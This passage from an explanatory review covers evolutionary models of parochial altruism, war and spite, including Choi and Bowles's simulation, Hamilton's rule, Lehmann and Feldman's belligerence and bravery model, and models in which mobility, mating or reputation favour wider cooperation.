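Choi and Bowles also published a step-by-step description of the program, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Every agent starts as a tolerant non-altruist, and a run lasts 50,000 generations. Each generation has five stages.

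1. Meeting: each group meets one other group, and a hostile meeting may lead to war.
2. Replacement: if one side wins, children of randomly chosen members of the winning group take the places of the dead in both groups.
3. Public good: the altruists in each group contribute, and everyone in the group shares the proceeds.
4. Reproduction: agents with a larger share of their group's total payoff are more likely to become parents. Each child has two parents and takes each trait from one of them at random, apart from occasional mutations. Every group again has 26 members.
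5. Migration: a quarter of each group enters a common pool, from which the program refills the groups at random.

When a parochial altruist mates with a tolerant non-altruist, their child is equally likely to be any of the four types. Choi and Bowles chose this rule so that inheritance would not link the two traits, which would have favoured their hypothesis.

The rules for war depend on the share of tolerant agents in each group and on Δ, the difference between the groups' shares of fighters.

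- The meeting is hostile with a probability of 1 minus the product of the two tolerant shares.
- A hostile meeting leads to war with probability Δ.
- The group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½Δ. Otherwise the war ends in a draw, so the weaker group never wins.
- Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14%.
- If the weaker group loses, each of its remaining members dies with probability 2.5Δ. A gap of 40 percentage points is therefore enough to kill them all.

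Evenly matched groups seldom go to war under these rules. Choi and Bowles base this on evidence that humans, like other primates, avoid damaging fights they are unlikely to win.

### One encounter

Suppose 20% of one group's members are tolerant and 80% are fighters, while 40% of the other's are tolerant and 50% are fighters. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 92%. The groups' shares of fighters differ by 30 percentage points, so a hostile meeting leads to war 30% of the time, and the stronger group wins 65% of those wars.

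| Outcome | Probability (%) | Expected deaths, stronger group | Expected deaths, weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful meeting | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostility without war | 64.4 | 0 | 0 |
| War ending in a draw | 9.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| War won by the stronger group | 17.9 | 2.9 | 20.0 |

Most of the deaths happen after the battle. About 2 of the weaker group's 13 fighters die in combat, and then three quarters of the group's 24 remaining members die because their side lost.

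Fighters are still more common after such a victory than before it. If everyone else in the stronger group is a tolerant non-altruist, about 69% of the children who replace the dead are fighters. The share of fighters then rises from 50% to about 64% in the conquered group and falls from 80% to about 77% in the conquering group. Across both groups it rises from 65% to 70%, although about 13 of the original 34 fighters have died. A draw lowers the share of fighters, because it kills only fighters.

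### Two lasting states

Over a long run, the population is usually in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of agents are altruists and about 15% are parochial, so most are tolerant non-altruists. In the warlike state, both figures are about 85%. On average, parochial altruists make up two-thirds of the population in the warlike state and 4% in the peaceful one, while three quarters of meetings are hostile in the warlike state and 24% in the peaceful one. The warlike averages don't quite fit the hostility rule, under which two groups that are each two-thirds parochial would be hostile 89% of the time, perhaps because they include some quieter generations.

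Wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of agents are parochial altruists. Above that range, groups are too evenly matched to fight often, so an extremely militant population can have fewer wars than a mixed one.

In the model's warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population per generation. Choi and Bowles regard this as modest, since Bowles's estimate from archaeological and ethnographic evidence was more than three times as high. The model therefore does not depend on more killing than he estimated, though his estimate is open to dispute.

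The population can switch between the two states in either direction. Random events such as migration, mutation and the pairing of groups occasionally move it far enough from one state that selection takes it to the other. A switch from peace to war can take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years at 25 years per generation. Choi and Bowles suggest that the success of groups of parochial altruists against other groups might help to explain how modern humans spread from Africa to Australia in no more than 10,000 years. This is speculative, and the speed of a transition doesn't show how soon one would begin. Transitions are infrequent, and a run of 50,000 generations would last 1.25 million years.

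Parochial altruists and war deaths both become rarer when groups are larger or migration is higher, because groups are then more alike. Under the war rules, deaths depend heavily on the gap between groups, Δ. In a hostile meeting, the expected share of the weaker group's non-fighters that die is Δ × (½ + ½Δ) × 2.5Δ. This is 1.4% for a gap of 10 percentage points and 14.6% for a gap of 30, so tripling the gap raises the share about tenfold.

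Chance alone makes these gaps larger between small groups than between large ones. If groups of 26 were random samples from a population in which half the agents fight, the share of fighters in two groups would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. For groups of 104, the average difference would be about half as large.

Harsher treatment of the losers increases both the number of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths. Raising the death rate among fighters increases war deaths at first, but beyond a certain point too few fighters survive for wars to be common. Plausible changes to how much altruists give up and how much others benefit make little difference.

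### Why neither trait spreads alone

If we ignore competition for places, Hamilton's rule says that selection favors altruism without hostility only when relatedness, r, is above one half, because the public good is worth only twice what the altruist gives up to provide it. In randomly formed groups of 26, r is only 1/26, or about 4%, if each agent counts as a member of its own group.

Even a much higher r would not let altruism spread in peacetime, because every group has 26 members in the next generation regardless of its payoffs. An altruistic group produces more of the public good but no additional offspring. As in Taylor's model, competition between neighbours cancels the benefit of helping them. Choi and Bowles imposed this condition so that altruism could spread only through war.

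Hostility without altruism fails because parochial non-altruists forgo the gains from peaceful meetings and, since they do not fight, cannot help their group conquer other groups.

An agent loses less by being parochial when more of the others are parochial too. If 85% of every group is tolerant, a tolerant agent can expect to gain about 0.016 per generation from peaceful meetings, which is more than it would give up by contributing to the public good. If only 15% is tolerant, peaceful meetings are so rare and bring so little that the expected gain is below 0.0001. An agent then loses almost nothing by being parochial, which helps to explain why the population can settle in either a mostly tolerant or a mostly parochial state.

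War also creates the assortment that altruism otherwise lacks. In the encounter above, victory benefits a group in which 80% are fighters at the expense of one in which 50% are. The difference between these shares is Δ, which is also the probability that hostility leads to war. The wars that happen therefore tend to be ones in which a fighter's sacrifice disproportionately benefits other fighters. Peaceful meetings favour tolerant agents in a similar way, because they tend to occur when both groups have many tolerant members.

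### Group selection and kin selection

In *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection* (2011), Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh confirmed and extended Choi and Bowles's result with further simulations. Multilevel selection, also called group selection, acts on a trait both within and between groups. Within each group, members that do not fight or contribute outcompete parochial altruists, but groups with more parochial altruists expand at the expense of other groups. The trait spreads when the effect between groups is larger.

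Many biologists regard this as kin selection described differently, since r can measure both the difference between groups and the relatedness within them. Choi and Bowles reply that their result does not depend on favoring close kin, because groups are fairly large and both mating and migration are random. Their agents indeed do not seek out relatives, but Hamilton's rule requires only that the agents who benefit are more likely than average to carry the same trait, and members of winning groups are.

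The economist Hannes Rusch warns in a 2014 review, *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, that assumptions about the frequency and structure of conflict can make group members highly related without the modeller intending it. In the encounter above, children from a single group fill 20 of the 26 places in the defeated group, and many of them share parents or grandparents. Migration dilutes these family ties every generation, but frequent conquest renews them.

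Conquest also opens up places outside the winners' own group, so their children compete less with one another. This competition then no longer cancels the benefit of altruism, as it does in peacetime, so altruism can spread.

Choosing between the two descriptions helps identify the facts on which the theory depends, though it does not affect whether the simulation is right. The theory requires that war was common enough, and that victors replaced the defeated often enough, to keep r high. A history of raids in which each side lost a few fighters and kept its territory would not have kept r high.

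Choi and Bowles give another argument against a kinship explanation, based on an experiment in Papua New Guinea. People gave more to members of their own language group, even though each gift cost the giver exactly what the recipient gained. With b equal to c, Hamilton's rule would not favour giving even between identical twins. The argument is weaker than it looks, because people may bring to an experiment habits that evolved where help benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper. Choi and Bowles's own explanation also relies on evolved habits carrying over, since the participants were not at war.

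### Attack, defence and the fighter's reward

Rusch also warns that fighters may benefit directly from fighting, in which case their behaviour is not altruism. Choi and Bowles accept that a fighter gets some direct benefit, because it makes its group more likely to win and shares in the gains. They report that the risk of death far outweighs this benefit, and that in most states of the population an agent would reduce its fitness by becoming a parochial altruist.

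The same encounter shows that the balance can differ between the two sides. Once the meeting has turned hostile, a fighter in the stronger group has a 4.2% chance of dying, while a non-fighter there has none. Fighting also raises the number of children it can expect to place in the two groups after a victory, from about 0.145 to 0.166 if each child counts as half for each parent. This increase offsets about half of the risk.

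A fighter in the weaker group has a 16.8% chance of dying. If it refused to fight, the gap between the groups would widen, making war and defeat more likely and raising its chance of dying to 19.2%. Fighting is therefore safer, even though the fighter can never win. This 2.4-point reduction in risk also outweighs the 0.0092 that an altruist loses on the public good, if a difference of 0.01 in payoff matters about as much as a 1% chance of death. In this encounter, then, the weaker side's fighters are acting partly in their own interest.

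An earlier paper by Rusch, *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict*, criticises models that treat war as a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, which leaves out the strategic differences between attack and defence. Studies of hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees suggest that the two can carry very different risks and benefits. A group may lose nothing by calling off an attack but everything by failing to defend itself. In simulations that model attack and defence separately, altruism is more likely to evolve for defence than for attack. This is a serious problem for the claim that altruism and aggression evolved together, because individuals can defend their group bravely without ever having been aggressive.

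How victors share their gains also matters. In the standard version, any surviving member of the winning group may have children who settle in the conquered group, whether or not that member fought. Choi and Bowles tried another version in which the victors kill fewer of the losers and only the victors' surviving fighters mate with the remaining losers. Parochial altruism evolved more readily in that version, but fighting is less altruistic there because fighters receive a reward that others in their group do not.

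Alternatively, the agents who decide to fight may not be the ones who suffer most of the harm. *Leaders of war* discusses a model in which warmongering evolves because it raises the fitness of leaders, even when their followers suffer. The supporting evidence comes from banded mongooses, whose dominant females appear to lead males into dangerous encounters with other groups to find mates in those groups. If leaders gain much more from war than followers do, war between groups does not by itself show that the individuals who started it were making a sacrifice.

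### Models without conquest

Some theorists have derived in-group altruism from conflicts in which no group exterminates another. In *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, Konrad and Morath (2011) analysed a contest between two groups and found stable combinations of altruism towards the in-group and spite towards the rival group. In *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, Cheikbossian (2021) explained how in-group favouritism can evolve when groups compete for a good that benefits only their own members. Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman had earlier modelled belligerence and bravery as separate traits.

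The model in Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri's *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (2021) has no conflict. It has two groups, the donation game and the same four strategies as the lattice model. As in Iyer and Killingback's calculation, agents meet others who use their own strategy with a fixed probability p, and random partners otherwise. As an illustration, the authors imagine that people who want to cooperate only with Christians tend to gather in churches, while people who want to cooperate with everyone join secular volunteer associations.

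If an ethnocentric agent's same-strategy partners all come from its own group, it gains b − c from each of these meetings. In random meetings, it pays c whenever it meets its own group, which happens with a probability equal to the group's share of the population, β. Egoists receive the same help from random partners without paying for it. Ethnocentric agents therefore do better than egoists when

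p(b − c) > (1 − p)βc, or p > βc / (b − (1 − β)c).

The threshold printed in the working paper has a plus sign in the denominator where these payoffs give a minus, but it also rises with group size. With b = 3 and c = 1, p must be above 0.29 in a group that makes up 80% of the population, but only above 0.09 in one that makes up 20%. At p = 0.2, members of the minority help one another, while the majority are egoists. Universal cooperators lose to ethnocentric agents at every value of p, because they also give up some of their payoff to help the other group.

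This model shows that cooperation confined to one's own group doesn't require war, provided that something else makes agents with the same strategy meet often. It doesn't explain what causes this assortment, which in Choi and Bowles's model results from the war rules. It also doesn't explain hostility, since its agents can withhold help but can't harm each other.

How groups treat each other may also depend on where migrants go. In Choi and Bowles's model, all migrants pass through one common pool, so nearby groups are no more closely related than distant ones. Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of intergroup cooperation*, separate local from long-distance dispersal and find that how individuals disperse strongly influences whether groups evolve to attack, tolerate or help one another. A single migration rate, such as Choi and Bowles's 25%, cannot represent the difference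 between local and long-distance dispersal.

*Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* looks for evidence in a species with intense competition between groups. Rival theories attribute human cooperation to shared childcare or the demands of finding food. Chimpanzees do not raise their young cooperatively, so if conflict with other groups makes them cooperate more, shared childcare cannot be the reason. Such evidence could show that conflict can promote cooperation, but not that it did so in human ancestors.

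### Genes or culture

Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They claim only that such genes, if they exist, could have evolved together with war. They also say that any conclusion about present-day behaviour would require a model that includes learning, because teaching and experience can easily redirect or override people's hostility.

Rusch and colleagues accept that the theory is logically consistent if ancestral conflicts were frequent and brutal enough and had the right structure, but they describe the evidence for those assumptions as mixed. Böhm and colleagues write that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation implausible. They consider a cultural interpretation more promising, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. They tested whether conflict makes people both more altruistic and more parochial,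 as the model predicts.

One test compared members of the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia. Some lived close to hostile groups, and others lived several days' walk away. Those living closer were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom but no more parochial. The pattern was reversed among 236 Americans who made decisions about two pairs of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters. They were slightly more parochial where they saw the most conflict than where they saw the least, but no more altruistic.

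Neither study assigned people to conflict at random, and they measured different things: one looked at whether people lived near an enemy, the other at how intense they perceived a conflict to be. The American result also conflicts with Choi and Bowles's model, in which each agent is either parochial or tolerant towards every other group. In the American study, the same person could be more parochial towards one group than towards another.

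## When selection favours paying to harm outsiders

Agents in the lattice model can withhold help but can't attack, so the model can't show whether selection would favour agents that harm outsiders when doing so lowers their own fitness. Agents in Choi and Bowles's model do attack, but the model's rules replace the dead with the winners' children. Hamilton's rule gives a more general condition for selection to favour such harm.

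### Negative relatedness

A spiteful act takes h away from its victim instead of giving it b, so Hamilton's rule, rb > c, becomes

−r × h > c.

Both h and c are positive, so r has to be negative. This is possible because r compares the victim with the rest of the population, rather than simply measuring the probability that two individuals share a gene. It falls below zero when the victim is less likely than the average member to carry the actor's genes.

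Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, shows how this can happen even when everyone outside the actor is equally similar to it. An individual's average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, is zero by definition. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the other N − 1 members must be slightly negative to balance that:

r = −1/(N − 1).

In a population of five, r is −¼, and selection favours harming others if the victim loses more than four times as much as the attacker. In a population of 1,600, about the number of agents on the standard lattice, the victim would have to lose more than 1,599 times as much. If an attacker risked a 1% chance of death to kill a victim, the victim would lose 100 times as much as the attacker, so selection would favour the attack only in populations of 100 or fewer. Hamilton, whom Gardner quotes, therefore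 dismissed spite as the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

Counting offspring gives the same result. If the population size is fixed and an attack reduces the attacker's offspring by c and the victim's by h, it leaves room for h + c more offspring. When all N members have an equal chance of filling that room, the attacker regains (h + c)/N on average. Selection favours the attack if this exceeds c, that is, if h/(N − 1) > c.

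By this count, the attacker ends up with more offspring than it would otherwise have had, so it has not made a sacrifice. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) concludes that indiscriminate harm is selfish whenever selection favours it. Its main example is the "super-territory", a territory larger than its owner needs. Patel and colleagues reanalysed the model and found that the owner benefits because its offspring face fewer rivals. Earlier theorists had explained the super-territory as a spiteful way of keeping others out.

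True spite, in which the attacker loses on balance, requires the attacker to choose its victims. The victims must be less similar to the attacker than the bystanders who benefit from their loss. Tags could matter because they give an attacker a way to choose.

### Who takes the victim's place

When the number of places is fixed, harming some individuals always helps others. In *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006) therefore count the effects on bystanders as well as on the attacker and the victim. Patel and colleagues do the same. Whether harm indirectly helps the attacker's relatives depends on who competes with the victim.

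Gardner, in a chapter written with Stuart West, applies this to bacteria that release toxins called bacteriocins. Making a toxin is expensive, and releasing it can kill the cell that made it. It kills other strains of the same species, while the producer's clones are immune. Let k be the share of the local group that are clones of the producer, and let a be the share of competition that takes place locally. Then

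r = −ak/(1 − ak).

The formula follows from counting places for offspring. The toxin frees h + c places. A fraction a of these goes to the local group, and the clones take a fraction k of the local places. The clones gain ak(h + c) places and lose c, so the toxin spreads when h × ak/(1 − ak) > c.

Suppose half the local group are clones. If all competition is local, selection favours harm as soon as the victim loses more fitness than the actor. If half of it is local, the victim must lose more than three times as much as the actor. If none is, r is zero and selection never favours harm, because strangers elsewhere take the victims' places. Local competition has the opposite effect on altruism, as in Taylor's model.

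In some wasps, a female lays one male and one female egg in a host insect, and each egg divides into a brood of identical siblings. Some larvae develop early, never reproduce, and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Food inside the host is limited, so the killings leave more for the killer's identical siblings.

Other cases are harder to classify. Males of some fig wasps fight to the death over females inside a single fig. Gardner counts this as spite if the males can recognise their brothers and attack only unrelated males, but nobody had tested whether they could. Patel and colleagues reply that without such recognition the fighting is extreme selfishness, and note that it becomes much more intense as the number of males in the fig falls. Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite*, would classify acts by their immediate effects and ignore what the actor later recovers from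 reduced competition. The disagreement is about terminology and doesn't affect which acts spread.

Harm that relies on a marker is also harder to get started than help. Suppose a gene gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them attack everyone without it. If a share p of the competitors carry the gene, a carrier's relatedness to non-carriers is −p/(1 − p). When p is 1%, selection favours the attack only if the victim loses more than 99 times as much fitness as the attacker. When p is 50%, the victim need only lose more than the attacker. A gene that made carriers help one another would face no such barrier, because relatedness between carriers is 1 however rare they are. Gardner points out that local competition lowers the barrier to harm, since a gene that is rare in the population can by chance be common among a few local rivals.

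This suggests that attack might evolve on the lattice, where competition for sites is very local, because an agent that killed a neighbour of another colour would free a site for its own offspring. But at a straight border, three of the victim's four neighbours share its colour, and their offspring could take the site too. The attacker alone would lose fitness, and most of the gain would go to the other side.

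### Belligerence and bravery

War can change who gets the vacant places. *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) models this without a simulation. The population has infinitely many groups, each with N men and N women. Each young adult, male or female, moves to a random group with probability m. Each group may then attack another, and an attacker wins with probability ω. After a victory, young adults from both groups compete for places in the conquered group. If they compete on equal terms, the victors take half the places when they kill no one and two thirds when they kill half the losers.

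Young men express two inherited traits, belligerence and bravery. Belligerence raises the chance that their group attacks, but it takes time and energy. Bravery raises the chance that the group wins, but it brings a risk of injury or death in battle.

Let ξ be the share of places that victors take in a conquered group, averaged over men and women. Let C be what belligerence costs a father in reproductive success, and B the increase in the chance of attack if every father in the group carried the trait. In large groups, belligerence spreads when

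C/B < 2ωξ(1 − m) / (N[1 − (1 − m)²]).

The full formula also corrects for the mixing of victors and losers in conquered groups, but the correction disappears when the victors take every place.

For N = 50, m = 0.1, ω = 0.5 and complete replacement of the losers, the limit is 0.095. If the trait made attack 10 percentage points more likely, each father could give up about 0.9% of his reproductive success for it. At 25% migration, the limit falls to 0.034 because group members are less closely related. Halving the group size doubles the limit because each man contributes more to the collective effect.

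The limit for bravery is higher by a factor of 2/ω, or four in this example, because bravery helps in both attack and defence, whereas belligerence helps only if the extra attack succeeds. Selection could therefore favour a trait that made victory 10 percentage points more likely even if it reduced a father's reproductive success by almost 4% per battle.

These figures are approximate, and a 2009 corrigendum by Lehmann and Feldman concerns the relatedness terms behind them. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, adds that the formulas fit wars fought before young adults move, although the original paper describes war as coming afterwards. The benefit is smaller when war follows the move, because some of the warriors are then immigrants, but the qualitative results hold in both cases.

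In this model, a belligerent man may benefit directly from fighting, because his sons may gain mates in the conquered group and his daughters may gain territory. Lehmann and Feldman can remove the effect of kinship by setting relatedness within groups to zero. Belligerence may still spread if the direct gain covers its cost, but in the example with 10% migration, the limit on that cost falls from 0.095 to 0.018. Kinship therefore accounts for about four fifths of the limit at 10% migration, and for a little over half at 25%, the rate that Choi and Bowles used. This is evidence against Choi and Bowles's suggestion that kin selection matters little to their result.

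Kinship matters even more if the victors take territory for women but no mates for men. Men then lower their own fitness and benefit only through female relatives, but both traits can still evolve.

The model assumes that fathers control their sons' behaviour, which makes war easier to evolve. A father is less closely related to his son than the son is to himself, so he is readier to risk the son's life. Lehmann and Feldman estimate that selection for bravery could be half as strong if sons decided for themselves. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* extends the model by giving control in turn to the young man, his mother, his father, and the genes he inherited from each parent.

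Selection for both traits also depends on what the victors take. Lehmann compares settling a defeated group's territory with carrying off resources that let the victorious group grow for one generation. When both produce the same number of extra descendants, selection is generally stronger if the victors settle the territory, because children raised on captured resources stay at home and compete with their relatives unless most of them migrate.

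Lehmann also finds that bravery can evolve in groups of any size if the outcome of a battle depends on the difference between the two sides' forces. A lead of one unit then helps as much in a large battle as in a small one, so selection for bravery does not weaken as groups grow. If the outcome depends on the ratio of forces instead, the same lead helps less in a larger battle: 11 against 10 wins 52% of the time, but 101 against 100 wins only 50.2%. Selection for bravery then fades as groups grow. The results for large groups therefore depend on which assumption fits real combat, and the theory cannot determine that.

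Mullon and Lehmann's later *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favors polymorphism in belligerence and bravery* models defence and offence separately and lets groups produce the resources that others raid. Selection in this model favours a mixture of types over a single level of aggression, as the paper's title indicates.

### Contests between two groups

In Konrad and Morath's model, two groups of n players compete for a prize worth Q to each member of the winning group. Each player chooses an amount of effort, which is subtracted from its payoff, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A player succeeds in evolutionary terms if its payoff is higher than the average payoff of the other players.

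In a contest between two groups of two for a prize of 12, players who cared only about their own payoffs would each make an effort of 1.5. The evolutionarily stable effort, Q/(2(2n − 1)), is 2, and each player then earns 4 on average. If one player cut its effort to 0.93, it would earn 4.14, the most it could get while the other three stayed at 2. But its two rivals would then earn 4.93 each and its teammate 3.07, an average of 4.31 across the three. Selection would remove the player because it would earn less than this average, even though its own payoff had risen.

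Different motives can produce the stable effort. In Böhm and colleagues' notation, α is the weight a player puts on its teammate's payoff and γ the weight it puts on each rival's. With two players per group, any combination that satisfies

α = 1/3 + 2γ, with α at least zero and γ at most zero,

is stable. A player may value its teammate's payoff at a third of its own and be indifferent to its rivals (α = 1/3, γ = 0). It may be indifferent to its teammate and willing to pay to hurt its rivals (α = 0, γ = −1/6). Or it may feel some of both (α = 1/9, γ = −1/9). With five players per group, the largest stable weights are only 0.028 for altruism and 0.022 for spite.

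Altruism and spite can substitute for each other in this model because both make a player fight harder, and selection acts only on how hard a player fights. The model therefore does not support Sumner's view that loyalty and hatred grow together.

The stable effort exceeds the self-interested effort by a fraction 1/(2n − 1), a third in the example. With N = 2n players, this is the same 1/(N − 1) that appeared as negative relatedness in a small population. Konrad and Morath note that completely reshuffling the groups between contests would not change the result, which rules out kinship as the cause. By Patel and colleagues' standard, the behaviour is selfish even when the motive is spiteful. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* similarly distinguishes evolutionary spite, examples of which are extraordinarily rare, from psychological spite.

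The result also depends on who competes with whom. If the four players had to compete with thousands of others to leave descendants, hurting two rivals would barely improve a player's standing, and the stable weights would shrink towards zero.

### How the models differ

Outside Choi and Bowles's model, hostility can spread without altruism, provided that the attacker or its relatives recover enough of what the victim loses.

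| Model | Who pays | Who gains | What the winner takes | Can hostility spread without altruism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate harm in a small population (Patel and colleagues) | The attacker, at first | Everyone except the victim, including the attacker | A share of the freed places | Yes, as selfishness |
| Bacterial toxins (Gardner) | The cell that makes the toxin | Its immune clones nearby | The victims' places in the local group | No separate altruism needed, but the harm must help kin |
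| Belligerence and bravery (Lehmann and Feldman) | Belligerent or brave men, and their fathers through them | Men who gain mates, women who gain territory, and their relatives | Some or all places in the conquered group | Yes, if the direct gain covers the cost |
| Contest between two groups (Konrad and Morath) | Each player, through its own effort | The player's own group | A prize for each member | Yes, spite alone can be stable |
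| Parochial altruism and war (Choi and Bowles) | Fighters on both sides, and the losing group | Surviving members of the winning group | The places of the dead | No |

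## The case that wider cooperation can win

On the standard lattice, universal cooperators do well only early on or under unusual settings, such as when many offspring differ in colour from their parent. Agents that refuse to help outsiders lose nothing by it there, because universal cooperators keep helping them. The stronger case for wider cooperation comes from models in which an agent that refuses outsiders can lose a partner, a mate or its reputation.

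### Agents that move and remember

De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, kept Hammond and Axelrod's payoffs, mutation rate and death rate but added mobility and memory. At the end of each period, every agent has a fixed chance of moving to a random empty site. Agents also inherit one of two ways of using their memories.

A group-based agent treats everyone of the same colour as interchangeable. It has one strategy for its own colour and another for other colours. Each strategy is always help, always refuse, tit for tat, or the opposite of tit for tat. When it plays tit for tat, it repeats what the last agent of that colour did to it. An individual-based agent ignores colour and has a single strategy. When it plays tit for tat with a neighbour, it repeats what that neighbour did to it last time.

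Without movement, 75% of agents were group-based after 30,000 periods, and most of those helped their own colour and refused others. When agents had a more than 2% chance of moving each period, about 80% were individual-based. About 70% of these played tit for tat, so reciprocators made up more than half the population. Reciprocators stop helping any neighbour that refuses them, whatever its colour, so they are not universal cooperators. When the chance of moving was above 10%, cooperation broke down and most agents refused to help.

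With 2% of agents moving and a tenth dying each period, only about 15% would ever move. But those that do move have offspring around their new site, which mixes the colours further. De and colleagues found that agents of one colour clustered less as mobility rose, and they argue that members of a group also became less alike in their strategies. A neighbour's own record still predicts its behaviour well when its colour no longer does.

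That record is useful only if neighbours meet again. Under the model's rules, two neighbours meet an average of 5.3 times if nobody moves, 4.5 times at 2% mobility and 2.9 times at 10%. Moderate movement therefore mixes the colours but preserves most of the repeated contact.

This result requires memory, because without it movement would mainly separate relatives, which undermines cooperation on the original lattice. The model does not show that mobility alone makes agents more generous to outsiders.

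A defender of the original result can reply that remembering individuals takes a lot of effort but carries no penalty in this model. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (Stewart and Raihani, 2023) adds such a penalty. As it rises, agents know fewer others individually and judge the rest by the average behaviour of their group. This makes cooperation harder to sustain, because one member's refusal to help barely changes the average of a large group. Agents stayed more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50 when the benefit of help was 20 times its cost, and of up to about 10 when it was five times its cost.

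*Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) describes a model in which agents learn from their own experience but see outsiders as more like one another than members of their own group are. That bias was enough to produce strong in-group favouritism, even though the group tags were arbitrary.

De and colleagues also looked for the effect of mobility in survey data from the 50 US states. They counted a state as more mobile if fewer of its residents were born there.

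| Measure | Correlation with mobility |
|---|---|
| Interest in the cultures of other countries | 0.61 |
| Americans should always buy American products | −0.65 |
| The government should restrict imports | −0.58 |
| Openness, a personality trait | 0.32 |

The first three correlations are large, but they are weak evidence for the model. People who are curious about other cultures may be more willing to move, in which case the attitude causes the mobility. A state with declining industries may attract few newcomers and also have many workers who want protection from imports. Two of the questions are about trade, and none is about how respondents treat people from other groups. The comparison also cannot distinguish moving for work from moving to live among one's own group, and De and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind of move might not reduce ethnocentrism.

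They also predict that group conflict will keep declining as people become more mobile. The simulation can't support this, because what they call "out-group hostility" is a refusal to help, and the simulated agents can't attack each other.

### When refusing outsiders costs a mate

In *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*, each agent has up to eight neighbours, and the program pairs it at random with one of them for mating. The pair can have a child only if at least one is willing to help the other. The child inherits each helping rule from a randomly chosen parent.

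Two ethnocentric agents of different colours cannot mate because neither would help the other, whereas a universal cooperator can mate with any neighbour. Ethnocentric agents at a border still gain from help they don't return, but they now lose potential mates there.

Universal cooperators dominated when the cost of helping was less than about 40% of the benefit, and ethnocentric agents dominated above that. This held whether mixed children took one parent's colour or formed a new group with others of the same mixed ancestry. But when mixed children counted as members of both parents' groups, ethnocentric agents won at every cost except the two highest, where egoists won.

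That last result is less of a defeat for wider cooperation than it looks, because the borders between groups had almost disappeared. The agents still inherited an ethnocentric rule, but an ethnocentric agent with no outsiders nearby helps everyone it meets, and hardly any outsiders were left.

The best reply is that this model rewards helping outsiders by assumption, because willingness to help determines who can mate. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplistic picture of mate choice. In Lima and colleagues' lattice runs, where agents also had two parents, ethnocentric agents still made up their usual 77% of the population.

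The paper also claims that universal cooperation need not reduce the total amount of help. In its main comparison, universal cooperators lose 20% as much as the recipient gains each time they help, while ethnocentric agents lose 60% as much, so the difference in total help may simply reflect the smaller loss. Across all the ratios of loss to gain tested, agents cooperated most when they could mate only within their own group.

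### Groups that agents can join and leave

Hales and Edmonds gave each of 1,000 agents a fixed ethnic marker and a cultural tag that the agent can change, such as a style of dress. Agents copy the tag, the helping rules and the definition of the in-group from agents with higher payoffs, rather than inheriting anything from parents. The in-group can be everyone, those with the same ethnicity, those with the same culture, or those who share both.

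With two ethnicities of equal size, about 80% of agents came to define their in-group by culture alone and about 20% by culture and ethnicity together. Almost none used ethnicity alone, and starting every agent as a pure ethnocentrist did not significantly change this. Agents helped in 92% of games, and 40% of that help crossed ethnic lines, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored ethnicity.

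As in Traulsen and Nowak's model, free-riders eventually ruin each group of helpers, and no group lasted more than 500 periods. Helping survives because new groups keep forming around unused tags, which could not happen if the tags were fixed ethnic markers.

Ethnic discrimination returned in unpredictable bouts. Small new groups sometimes contained only one ethnicity by chance, so a rule that also required recipients to share the helper's ethnicity excluded nobody in the group. If the group grew and became mixed, its members kept the rule and then refused to help half of the group. Help between ethnicities could almost disappear for long periods while the total amount of help stayed high. Discrimination was worse in populations below 500, where an average of about 40% of agents used the stricter rule. It was rarer with more ethnicities, with about 4% of agents using the rule when there were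 four ethnicities and 2% when there were eight.

A defender of the original result has a strong case that these agents are as ethnocentric as ever by the definition used for the lattice. 87% of them had the rule of helping their in-group and refusing everyone else, and less than 1% of help crossed cultural lines. The difference is that the group marker is now one that anyone can copy, rather than one that nobody can alter. That could matter a great deal to an ethnic minority, but it doesn't show that agents learned to help outsiders.

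The model also depends on agents playing mostly within their own in-group while copying from the whole population, which is much of the reason cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. Hales and Edmonds add that cooperation would probably not emerge if agents could copy only the traits that benefited them.

### Reputations for individuals and for groups

Indirect reciprocity can reward help between agents that never meet again. Agents help those with a good reputation, and they earn a good reputation through their own choices. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, Masuda (2012) assumes that agents know the individual reputations of their own group's members but judge each outsider by the reputation of the outsider's group.

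The outcome depends on the norm that observers use to judge each choice. Under "simple standing", the only bad choice is refusing to help someone with a good reputation. Under "stern judging", helping someone with a bad reputation is also bad. Observers may use different norms to judge how members of their group treat each other, how those members treat outsiders, and how other groups behave. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norms and behaviour.

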